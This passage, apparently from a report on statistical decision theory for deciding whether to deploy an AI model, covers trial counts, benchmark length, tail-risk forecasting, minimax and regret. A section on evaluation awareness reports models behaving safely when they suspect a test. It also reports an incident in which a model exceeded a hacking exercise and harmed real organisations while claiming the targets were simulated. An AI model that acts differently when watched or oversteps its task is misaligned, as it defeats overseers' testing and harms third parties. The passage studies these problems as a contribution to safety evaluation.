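How much evidence the developer needs depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Kaur derives the threshold from the Bayes rule. Let L be the loss from deploying a dangerous model divided by the loss from holding a safe one. After a clean run, deploying has an expected loss of L times the probability of danger, and holding has an expected loss of 1 times the probability of safety. Deploying is at least as good if the odds of danger are no higher than 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the developer should deploy if:

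likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If deploying a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as holding a safe one and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be at most 0.01, which is the hundredfold fall in the last row of the table above. At p = 0.01 the developer needs 915 clean trials, which is feasible. At p = 0.0001 it needs 92,097, which is close to Kaur's limit.

The number of trials needed also depends on the prior. A developer that starts with a 5% probability of danger has prior odds of 1 to 19, so a likelihood ratio of 0.19 is enough, and at p = 0.01 it needs only 330 clean trials. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the loss ratio L. Each tenfold increase in L adds about 457 trials at p = 0.01, so a loss ratio of a million to one requires 2,743. A developer can meet any fixed loss ratio if a dangerous model's harm rate is high enough to test for, but it must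 first put a number on L.

### How far current benchmarks reach

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published sets of test prompts. At p = 0.01, seven of the eight are long enough to keep the probability of a false clean run below 5%. At p = 0.001, a dangerous model would pass StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73.1% of the time and AdvBench's 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. Even the longest set, with 2,100 prompts, falls short of the 2,995 needed to keep that probability below 5%.

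A prompt set can be long enough to put an upper bound on one model's harm rate but too short to show that another model is safer. If a new model cuts the harm rate from 0.01 to 0.005, a standard statistical test has a 14.9% chance of detecting the improvement with the shortest set and a 59.3% chance with the longest. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

The audit's calculations use only the length of each set, so they do not rank the sets by quality. Published estimates of harm rates for leading models are sparse, so Kaur assumed the rates and warns that the exact percentages depend on them. The sets also measure different things. For example, XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty for the formulas, which follow from a 1983 result.

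Improving a test can provide more evidence than making it longer. In *red teaming*, people or programs search for prompts that bring out dangerous behaviour. Kaur treats a whole search as one trial, because each prompt in it depends on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose a search succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed search multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. At p = 0.001, a developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same effect. If the search instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failed search would lower the odds by only a third.

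These success rates are illustrative. To measure the actual rates, a developer has to run the search on models it knows to be dangerous or safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability for such purposes but almost never report how often the search succeeds on them. Kaur thinks the most important open question about these results is whether adaptive searches can reduce the number of trials needed to find very rare behaviour.

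### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

A developer can learn more by estimating the probability that a given prompt leads to a harmful answer than by scoring each trial as a pass or a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the 313 StrongREJECT questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

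In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that an evaluation is too small to show. They convert each prompt's probability q of producing a failure into a score, −ln(−ln q), and keep the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. By extending the line, they can use a test of 1,000 prompts to predict, for example, how likely the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is to produce a failure.

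This works only if the line stays straight beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

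They tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

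Whether a forecast is too low or too high matters for deployment. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. A developer that would lose far more by deploying a dangerous model than by holding back a safe one should penalise underestimates more heavily.

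Estimating by brute force how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method matched the brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

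The study then used 30% of a collection of 7,725 reworded questions to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%, and reported reliable results. This was a fairly easy test because the split was random, so versions of the same question could fall on both sides. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and an automated judge of harm, which can make mistakes.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events using only a model's answers. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, one in ten long answers is very long, and one in ten very long answers is extremely long, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude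 Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. But they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

All these methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it would do. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extended at most a thousand times beyond the test data, whereas popular models receive billions of prompts a day. If the trend bends even slightly, a forecast extended to that scale could be far off.

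### Correlated prompts and unrepresentative tests

The calculations above assume that trials are independent, but many benchmarks contain several versions of the same template. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research to estimate how many independent trials a benchmark is worth:

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

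Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. Adding versions of the same templates helps less and less, and with 20 templates and the same correlation, the effective number of prompts can never exceed 200. New templates would raise that limit. The correction is approximate, but correlation of this kind always makes a false clean run more likely.

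Published results can leave readers unable to work out how often a model's responses are harmful. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, which stated that 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of these were harmful. The rate per response matters more to users than the rate per prompt.

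A large, varied set of prompts can still differ from real use. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble actual attacks. Kaur found no large public collection of attacks that could be used to test this.

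Small changes in the wording of a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Angell and colleagues often saw changes this large when they had another model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the target model. For Phi-4, rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability from about one in a million to 0.19.

If a test leaves out a kind of request that makes up one in 1,000 real requests, and the model responds harmfully to half of those, it does harm in one of every 2,000 real uses. Yet it may pass such a test of any length.

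### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real uses but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves safely in those. Its harm rate in testing is then 0.1%, so it passes 520 trials 59.4% of the time, instead of the 0.5% expected if it behaved as it does in real use. More trials would eventually expose this model, but they would not expose one that recognised every test and behaved safely in all of them.

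Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, for evaluation awareness. The findings matter beyond the organisations with access to Mythos because anyone can use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural tests to see whether the two were linked. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to affect a concrete choice, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) summarises the results and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. Without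 that estimate, a developer can't correct the measured harm rate for the effect. In its August risk report, Anthropic had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse in a test than in use. For example, in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were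 simulated.

That doesn't justify ignoring such failures. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### When the data cannot tell the states apart

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. If training made the models safer, they should also behave better in real use, but they may not if they only recognised the test. Both explanations predict good results in the test, so repeating it can't show which is right.

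Econometricians call this an *identification problem*. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) define it as an inference problem that does not shrink as the sample grows. Their main example is missing data. If a third of people refuse to answer a survey, surveying more people with the same refusal rate doesn't reveal what the refusers would have said. For an AI developer, the missing data are the model's actions when it does not suspect a test.

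In the extreme case, safe and dangerous models produce every result with the same probability. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the odds of danger after the test equal the prior odds. A developer with a loss ratio of 100 to 1 should deploy only if it already thought the odds of danger were at most 1 to 100. Under any decision rule based on the test, the developer would deploy dangerous models as often as safe ones, so it could do equally well by skipping the test and deploying at random at that rate.

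Dominitz and Manski see only two remedies, a different kind of data or an assumption about what is missing. For example, a developer might assume that the harm rate in real use is at most ten times the rate in testing. The bound of 0.57% from 520 clean trials would become 5.7%. Assuming the two rates are equal would keep the bound at 0.57%, but that assumption is harder to believe. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility."

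A limited release could provide better data because it shows how the model behaves with real users. Jones and colleagues suggest such small trials to make test prompts more like real ones. But users' requests change over time and attackers adapt to the model, so drawing a conclusion about later use from even these data requires a further assumption.

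## Ruling out dominated rules and setting a cut-off when losses are bounded

In the running example, holding a model loses 1 and deploying it loses D × p, where p is the harm rate. If the developer knows D, no loss can exceed D and the only unknown is p. The developer can then apply Wald's criteria in order, first removing dominated rules and then choosing among the rest.

### Why cut-off rules are enough

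A developer who runs ten trials may see from zero to ten failures. The developer can deploy or hold after each of these 11 results, which gives 2,048 possible rules. Most are absurd, such as deploying after three failures but not after two. Under a *cut-off rule*, the developer deploys if and only if it sees at most c failures. There are only 12 cut-off rules for ten trials, including "always deploy" and "always hold".

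Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, proved that cut-off rules are sufficient for problems of this kind. Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, apply the result to a doctor who must choose between a standard treatment with a known success rate and a new one tested in a trial. The running example has the same form, with holding as the standard treatment and a trial without dangerous behaviour as a success. If p is never exactly 0 or 1, the admissible rules are the cut-off rules, including those that let the developer randomise when the number of failures equals the cut-off.

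For example, if D is 1,000, deploying is better than holding when p is below 0.001. Suppose a developer runs 999 trials, deploys after exactly one failure and holds after a clean run. It could instead deploy after a clean run and hold after exactly one failure.

| Harm rate | Better action | Probability of one failure | Probability of a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Deploy | 30% | 61% |
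| 0.001 | Either | 37% | 37% |
| 0.003 | Hold | 15% | 5% |

After the swap, the developer deploys the safer model twice as often and the more dangerous one a third as often. The new rule does as well as the old one at a harm rate of 0.001 and better at every other rate between 0 and 1, so it dominates the old rule.

The same argument works for any two results. The probability of j failures divided by the probability of a larger number k is proportional to [(1 − p)/p]^(k − j), which falls as p rises. This property, called a *monotone likelihood ratio*, means that fewer failures are always stronger evidence of a lower harm rate. If the two results are not equally likely at the break-even rate, the developer lowers its chance of deploying after k failures and raises it after j failures, by amounts that keep its overall chance of deploying at that rate unchanged. Repeating this step turns any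 rule into a cut-off rule that is at least as good at every harm rate.

Karlin and Rubin's theorem also covers other common distributions, such as the normal and the Poisson, and any finite number of actions. If restricted release is a third option between deploying and holding, and the losses meet the theorem's conditions, the developer needs two cut-offs instead of one.

Expected loss is only an average, which might trouble someone worried about catastrophes. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, share some of this concern and propose comparing the whole distribution of losses in each state. In the running example, the two comparisons agree because the only possible losses for a given p are 1 and D × p, so a rule that makes the wrong action less likely improves both the average and the distribution.

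### Every cut-off is best for some prior

The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Wald's work of 1947, connects admissible rules with priors. Under its conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, prove a version with three conditions:

- The set of states is compact. For harm rates, this means that the set includes its end points and does not stretch to infinity.
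- Each rule's expected loss varies continuously with the state.
- The set of achievable risk functions is closed from below. If rules can come ever closer to a risk function on the lower edge of the set, some rule achieves it.

The running example meets all three when p can be anything from 0 to 1, because the expected loss is a polynomial in p and there are finitely many results and actions.

In the proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in each state. These points form a convex set because rules can be mixed. At any admissible point, a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two states) can touch the set without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives a weight to each state. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior under which no rule has a lower average loss than the one at the point of contact.

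If the conditions fail, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules, or its prior weights may sum to infinity. This can happen when losses are unbounded, because an endless list of worse and worse states is not compact.

To see what a cut-off implies about beliefs, suppose D is 1,000 and the harm rate is either 0.0005 or 0.002. After 1,000 trials, the Bayes rule depends on the prior odds as follows.

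| Prior odds of the higher rate | Bayes rule |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | Always hold |
| 1 to 1 | Deploy after a clean run |
| 1 to 3 | Deploy after at most one failure |
| 1 to 10 | Deploy after at most two failures |

The more confident the developer is in the lower rate, the more failures it accepts, and a developer certain of the lower rate always deploys. Admissibility therefore rules out blunders, such as deploying only when failures exceed a cut-off, but does not determine how cautious the developer should be.

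Savage thought that the study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. The theorem partly supports him, because a developer with an admissible rule acts as if it had a prior. But the theorem doesn't determine which prior a developer should adopt, and an outsider who sees only the cut-off can't recover the prior, since many priors lead to the same rule.

Dominated rules can also be hard to recognise in more complex problems than this one. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi give the standard example, in which a statistician estimates three or more unknown averages from one noisy measurement of each. Whatever the true averages are, an estimator that pulls all the measurements towards zero has a lower expected total squared error than the seemingly sensible one that uses each measurement as the estimate. A further estimator dominates the one that pulls towards zero.

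### Why a minimax developer ignores the evaluation

"Always hold" has an expected loss of 1 at every harm rate. Any other rule allows deployment after at least one result, and a model whose harm rate p is strictly between 1/D and 1 will sometimes produce that result. If A is the probability of deployment, the expected loss is 1 + A × (Dp − 1), which is more than 1 for such a model. "Always hold" is therefore the only minimax rule, however many trials the developer runs, even though no loss can exceed D.

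Under the minimax criterion, a tiny increase in the worst-case expected loss can outweigh a large gain elsewhere. Suppose D is 1,000 and the developer deploys only after 10,000 clean trials. The highest expected loss is about 1.0000017, reached at a harm rate of 0.0011. For a model with a harm rate of 0.00001, the expected loss is about 0.10, compared with 1 if the developer never deploys. A minimax developer would give up that reduction of 0.9 to avoid a possible increase of less than two millionths.

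In the earlier one-test example, the minimax developer used the test because holding lost 1 if the model was safe and 0 if it was dangerous. The worst outcome of holding was a missed chance to deploy, which evidence could help avoid. In the running example, holding loses 1 even when it is the right action, and no evidence can reduce that loss. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show more generally that keeping the existing policy regardless of the data is a minimax choice if that policy can turn out as badly in states where it is the right choice as in any other state.

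Savage objected to this feature of minimax in the 1950s. According to Sadler (2015), his main concern was that a decision maker might ignore even "extensive" information. By the 1972 edition of his book, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

Defenders reply that a developer without a prior, the case Wald had in mind, may value a guaranteed ceiling on expected loss more than a gain it can't be sure of. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that ignoring relevant information can even be the better policy when someone's uncertainty is represented by a set of probabilities. One reason is *dilation*, in which new information widens the range of probabilities. For example, a developer may know that 1% of a model's answers are harmful and that the model suspects a test half the time, but not how the two are related. Once the developer learns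 that the model suspected a test, the developer knows only that the harm rate for such answers is between 0% and 2%.

Dilation is a good reason to be careful with some kinds of evidence, but not to ignore independent trials with a known probability model. In the running example, minimax leads to holding because of how it compares losses, not because the trials are hard to interpret. The case for minimax there depends on whether the developer wants to keep its expected loss at or below 1 no matter what it gives up to do so, in which case it has no use for an evaluation.

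### Regret and the number of trials

Savage's alternative, regret, leaves out losses that no action could avoid. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, points out that a minimax-regret rule therefore guards against states in which the choice of action matters a great deal.

In the running example, the expected regret depends on which side of 1/D the harm rate falls:

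- If p is above 1/D, holding is right and the expected regret is A × (Dp − 1).
- If p is below 1/D, deploying is right and the expected regret is (1 − A) × (1 − Dp).

"Always hold" has a maximum regret of 1, at a harm rate of zero. "Always deploy" has a maximum regret of D − 1.

For the rule "deploy after a clean run", A = (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np). With D = 1,000 and 1,000 trials, the maximum regret from deploying dangerous models is about 0.14. The maximum regret from holding safe ones is larger, about 0.20, and occurs at a harm rate near 0.00044, where a model is worth deploying but fails at least once in 36% of evaluations. The rule's maximum regret is therefore about 0.20, compared with 1 for always holding.

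With only 100 trials, the same rule does much worse. A model with a harm rate of 0.011 has a clean run a third of the time, and deploying it loses about 11. The rule's maximum regret is about 3.3, so always holding is better, with a maximum regret of 1. The developer can reduce this further by deploying with probability q after a clean run and holding otherwise. The maximum regret is then 3.3q from deploying dangerous models and 1 − q from holding safe ones. These are equal when q is about 0.23, which lowers the overall maximum to about 0.77.

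A short derivation gives the number of trials at which "deploy after a clean run" starts to beat "always hold". The regret from holding safe models is always below 1, so only the regret from deploying dangerous ones matters. The expression e^(−np) × (Dp − 1) is highest when p = 1/D + 1/n, where it equals:

(D/n) × e^(−(1 + n/D))

This is below 1 when D/n is below about 3.59, so the developer needs more than about D/3.6 clean trials, or 278 if D is 1,000.

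That is far fewer than a confidence bound requires. With D = 300, the developer needed 898 clean trials to be 95% confident that p was below 1/300, but 83 are enough for "deploy after a clean run" to have a lower maximum regret than "always hold". The numbers differ because regret weighs the loss from deploying a harmful model against the loss from withholding a harmless one. With D = 1,000 and 278 trials, a model with a harm rate of 0.0046 passes 28% of the time, and deploying it loses 4.6 instead of 1. Under minimax regret, this is no worse than withholding a harmless model every time. A developer that thinks it is worse has probably set D too low.

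### How many failures to accept

Manski and Tetenov find the exact minimax-regret rule by changing a cut-off rule gradually from "always hold", through partial randomisation at each count, to "always deploy". As the rule moves towards "always deploy", the highest regret from deploying dangerous models rises and the highest regret from holding safe ones falls. The minimax-regret rule is at the single point where the two are equal.

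They compare this rule with two simpler ones. Under the *plug-in rule*, the developer treats the observed failure rate as the true one and deploys if it is below 1/D. Under a *test-based rule*, the developer deploys only if a standard statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the model is too dangerous. The test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true. In the running example with D = 1,000, the maximum regrets are as follows.

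| Rule | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test-based rule | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Plug-in rule | 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Minimax-regret rule | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With 100 or 1,000 trials, even a clean run, with no failures, doesn't pass the 5% test, so the test-based developer never deploys. With 5,000 trials, the test-based developer accepts up to one failure and the plug-in developer accepts up to four. Requiring a clean run in 5,000 trials would be too strict, with a maximum regret of 0.54, because most models with a harm rate of 0.0003 would fail at least once. For 1,000 trials, the minimax-regret rule is to deploy after a clean run and to deploy with a probability of about 0.15 after a single failure.

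Manski and Tetenov found a similar pattern for medical treatments with known success rates of 25% and 75%. The plug-in rule's maximum regret was close to that of the minimax-regret rule, while the test-based rule's was typically about five times as large as the minimax-regret rule's. But the plug-in rule can be dangerous when harm is rare and trials are few. In the running example, 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the harm rate is below one in 1,000.

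The test-based rule does have lower regret when the model is dangerous. It favours holding because convention sets the two error rates differently. In their 2023 paper, Manski and Tetenov cite guidance for medical trials that allows a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one. They consider this asymmetry illogical because the error rates don't depend on how large a loss each error causes. A developer that wants more caution can raise D, which makes the reason for the caution explicit.

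### When more trials cannot settle the choice

These calculations assume that the developer knows D. If it knows only that D is between 500 and 2,000, losses are still bounded, but at a harm rate of 0.001 the loss from deploying could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. Even unlimited trials would not show whether deploying is better than holding. A model that behaves differently when its inputs look like a test creates the same difficulty. Economists call a problem *partially identified* if perfect data would narrow down the answer without settling it.

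Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in a broad class of partially identified problems, every rule is admissible, however strange, so admissibility can't rule any out. They prove this for normally distributed data and extend it to other distributions, including those for counts of failures like the ones in the running example.

The earlier swap, which moves deployment from one failure to a clean run, makes deployment less likely at harm rates above 0.001. But if D is 500, deploying a model with a harm rate of 0.0015 loses 0.75, which is less than holding would lose, so the swap makes the rule worse in that state. For any harm rate between 0.0005 and 0.002, some values of D favour deploying and others favour holding. A rule that dominated another would therefore have to give the same probability of deployment as the other throughout this range. That probability is a polynomial in p, and two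 polynomials that agree over a whole range are identical, so the two rules would be the same and neither could dominate the other.

Any uncertainty about D produces this result. Admissibility therefore no longer rules out even a rule that deploys after one failure but not after zero failures. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because an admissible rule can still be much worse than another rule in most states. Montiel Olea and colleagues also read the result more optimistically, as showing that the unusual rules other researchers have proposed for such problems are at least not dominated.

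Minimax doesn't help here either, because the minimax rule is still to always hold. Minimax regret still produces a usable rule, but the rule often involves choosing at random. If a developer knew that p was 0.001, deploying would have a maximum regret of 1 (if D is 2,000) and holding a maximum regret of 0.5 (if D is 500). Deploying with probability 1/3 lowers the maximum regret to 1/3, and no number of trials can reduce it further.

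Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, showed when randomizing becomes necessary for normally distributed data. In a simple case, a policy maker has an estimate of a new policy's benefit, but the benefit that matters may differ by up to k from the one measured. If k is at most about 1.25 standard errors, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive. If k is larger, no such cut-off is optimal, and the maximum regret is k/2 no matter how precise the estimate is.

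Beyond that point, Montiel Olea and colleagues found infinitely many minimax-regret rules, which have the same maximum regret but can lead to different decisions. Suppose k is two standard errors and the estimate is two standard errors above zero. The policy maker adopts the policy for certain under the rule that randomises least often, but with a probability of about 95% under a rule that Yata derived. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the rule that randomises least often, partly because policy makers may find randomising difficult.

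Extra data can also become worthless under minimax regret, so Savage's objection to minimax partly applies to it too. Stoye studied a choice between two treatments when part of the population never appears in the sample. If 10% is missing and outcomes range from 0 to 1, the maximum regret can't fall below 0.05. It reaches exactly that value at some finite sample size, and further observations don't lower it. If at least half the population is missing, the sample size makes no difference. In a related criticism, Parmigiani showed in 1992 that a minimax-regret decision maker may refuse to pay anything for some relevant experiments. Sadler discusses this criticism but concludes that regret is more resilient than it suggests.

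### Should a launch ever be random?

A developer could follow a rule that gives a 23% chance of deployment either by drawing lots to decide whether to release the model to everyone or no one, or by releasing it to 23% of users. Economists usually have the second in mind, because a health authority can give a new drug to some patients and the old one to the rest. Manski has shown that minimax regret commonly leads to such divided treatment when the better option is uncertain. As with a diversified investment, some of the allocation is certain to be wrong, but not all of it.

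Releasing to a fraction of users has clear advantages over deciding the whole launch by lottery. If harm and benefit both grow in proportion to use, releasing to 23% of users gives the same expected loss as a 23% chance of full release, but the outcome doesn't depend on a single draw. The developer can also learn from the first users before widening access. In work on drug approval, Manski suggested allowing greater use of a drug as the evidence for it strengthens.

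Manski and Tetenov's 2007 paper gives another reason to divide. If the decision maker is risk-averse, meaning that an additional loss matters more when things are already going badly, a divided treatment can be better than any all-or-nothing rule. Cut-off rules remain sufficient under mild risk aversion, but strong enough risk aversion can make them inadmissible. This argument doesn't support a lottery, because a risk-averse decision maker would prefer a certain division with the same average.

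However, catastrophic harm may not be proportional to use. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that the usual analysis of divided treatment assumes that treating one person does not affect others. But a user who builds a weapon with a model's help can harm people who never used the model. Suppose each user is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others, and a full release would have a 99% chance of leading to one. A release to 23% of users would still have a 65% chance. If one early user could copy the model and spread it, limiting the release might reduce the danger even less.

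In such cases a developer can achieve the calculated guarantee only by randomising, and there are good reasons not to. Two developers with identical evidence could make opposite decisions, and each could justify its decision only by the random draw. A board would also find it hard to explain to the victims of a disaster that the company had released the model by chance. A developer with a prior never needs to randomise, because at least one action is best after each result.

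Running more trials can often replace randomising. With D = 1,000 and 100 trials, randomising lowers the maximum regret to 0.77. A developer could get the same guarantee without randomising by running about 340 trials and deploying only if none of them failed. Extra trials are no substitute when the developer doesn't know D or how the system will behave in real use. In the example with D between 500 and 2,000, the best rule without randomisation has a maximum regret of 0.6 even if the developer knows p exactly, compared with 1/3 for the best randomised rule. Most developers would probably still be right to accept the higher maximum regret and not randomise.

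### How the list of options affects regret

Dominitz and Manski define regret relative to the best available action, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others, a weakness that minimax lacks. Suppose a developer is choosing between holding a model and a restricted release, with these losses.

| Action | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 7 | 0 |
| Restricted release | 3 | 6 |
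| General release | 0 | 20 |

If general release is not an option, holding has a maximum regret of 4 and restricted release a maximum regret of 6, so the developer should hold. If general release becomes possible, the best loss for a safe model falls from 3 to 0. The maximum regret is then 7 for holding, 6 for restricted release and 20 for general release. The developer should therefore switch to restricted release, although it has learned nothing about the model and rejects the new option. The rejected option still affects the choice if the developer randomises, because adding it raises the best probability of restricted release from 0.4 to 0.7.

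This matters because someone has to decide which options to consider. A product team that wanted a release could propose a more extreme one to make its preferred version look moderate. This would not change the minimax choice, which is restricted release with or without the third option.

A supporter of regret can answer that the list of options matters, because a developer that withholds a safe model gives up more when general release is possible than when restricted release is the most it could do. This answer is reasonable for options the developer could actually carry out. It is weaker for options that law or the company's own policy already excludes, so the developer should remove those before calculating regret.

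### Computing rules for larger problems

When the only unknown is a single harm rate, a developer can find the minimax-regret rule by adjusting one cut-off. There may be no such shortcut if the state also includes the severity of harm and rivals' actions. Finding an exact minimax rule is computationally intractable in general.

Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, instead look for a rule whose worst case is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best possible. The user first lists the candidate rules. The algorithm, known as Hedge, then works as follows:

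1. Give every rule the same weight, and treat the weights as the probabilities of a random mix.
2. Find the state in which the current mix has the highest expected loss.
3. Reduce the weight of each rule according to its expected loss in that state, so that the worst performers lose the most weight.
4. Repeat, and use the average of all the mixes.

The method works for regret as well as loss. If there are I candidate rules and none has an expected loss above M, 2M² × ln(I)/ε² rounds are enough. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also mention another method from 2025, based on *fictitious play*, in which two simulated players repeatedly respond to each other's past moves. Their own method has the advantage of a known stopping point, but each round still requires finding the worst state, which can be difficult.

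Suppose a developer with D = 1,000 and 100 trials wants to come within 0.05 of the lowest maximum regret. If it considers only "always hold" and "deploy after a clean run", M is about 3.3 and roughly 6,100 rounds are enough. If it includes all 102 cut-off rules, "always deploy" raises M to 999, and the guarantee requires about 3.7 billion rounds. Leaving out the obviously reckless rules makes the calculation practical again, but the guarantee still requires a finite M, and a developer that can't bound D may not have one.

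## How unbounded losses break worst-case and dominance comparisons

In the running example, a developer that can't bound D has to treat it as an unknown severity, s, that is part of the state. The loss from deploying is then s × p, which has no upper limit.

The trials still provide evidence about p but none about s.

### When only deploying has an unbounded loss

Suppose first that, as before, holding loses 1 in every state, so a rule that leads to deployment with probability A has an expected loss of 1 + A × (sp − 1). For every rule except "always hold", A is above zero at any harm rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the expected loss grows without limit as s increases. "Always hold" is therefore the only rule with a finite worst-case expected loss.

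When D was known, minimax led to holding, but minimax regret allowed the developer to deploy after enough clean trials. With unbounded losses, both lead to holding. "Always hold" has a regret of at most 1, while the regret of any other rule is A × (sp − 1) when sp is above 1, which has no upper limit.

We can see how this happens by capping s and then raising the cap. The table gives the developer's maximum regret from deploying dangerous models after a clean run.

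| Ceiling on severity | 10,000 trials | 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 36 | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 36,800 | 368 |
| 1 trillion | 36.8 million | 368,000 |

When the ceiling on losses is far above the number of trials n, the maximum regret is about 0.37 times the ceiling divided by n. Running a hundred times as many trials makes the maximum regret a hundred times smaller, but a ceiling a hundred times higher cancels the gain. The developer can run enough trials to make testing better than never deploying for any fixed ceiling, but no number of trials is enough if losses are unbounded.

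Almost nothing else in the problem affects the answer. The developer has to hold whether it has seen ten clean trials or ten million, and would still have to hold if holding lost a million instead of 1, because a million is finite. Deploying with a probability of one in a billion doesn't help, and neither does releasing the model to 1% of users if harm is proportional to use, because a small fraction of an unlimited loss is still unlimited. A trial on isolated computers would have a finite worst case only if the isolation capped the harm.

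Minimax can be too cautious even when losses have a ceiling. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of an insurer that, under minimax, would sell a policy only to a customer willing to pay more in premiums than the policy could ever pay out. Engineers who plan for the worst case usually limit it first. For example, *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) mentions a method for judging a building's safety in the worst possible earthquake up to a given magnitude. The developer here has no such limit on s.

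### When holding has an unbounded loss too

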